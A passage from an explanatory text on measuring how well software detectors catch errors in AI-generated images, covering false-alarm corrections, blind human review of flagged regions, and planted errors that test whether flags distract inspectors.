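For model A and the first detector, this gives (0.70 − 0.61)/(0.91 − 0.61), or 30%. When $H$ and $F$ are close together, small errors in either can change the result substantially. If the operator had measured $F$ as 58% instead of 61%, the estimate for B would be 18% instead of 10%. The operator needs separate figures for each model, as with people's noticing rates. Inspecting a few hundred images per model by hand would give a rough measure.

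People who check the software's flags should see each flagged region enlarged beside the whole image, without the name of the model that generated it. They should be asked both whether the flagged region contains an error and whether the rest of the image does. If they were asked only about the region, they would clear an image with a malformed hand when the software had wrongly flagged the end of a banana.

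Even with both questions, people may stop looking elsewhere once the software has flagged part of an image. Finding one abnormality on an X-ray makes radiologists less likely to report a second, and a flag could have the same effect. People may also assume that an image without flags has no errors. None of the detector studies described here measured either effect, so an operator has to test for both.

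The simplest safeguard is to have people fully inspect a random sample of images before they see any of the software's flags. Comparing their marks with the software's shows what each misses and provides the data for the two-inspector estimate, with the software as the second inspector. If people see the flags first, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

The operator can also plant errors that the software fails to flag and show the same images to two groups, one with a flag on some other region and one without flags. If people find 60% of these errors without flags but 45% when a flag marks something else, the flags are drawing attention away from the rest of the picture. People should then search each image before the flags appear, which takes longer but prevents the flags from influencing where they look.
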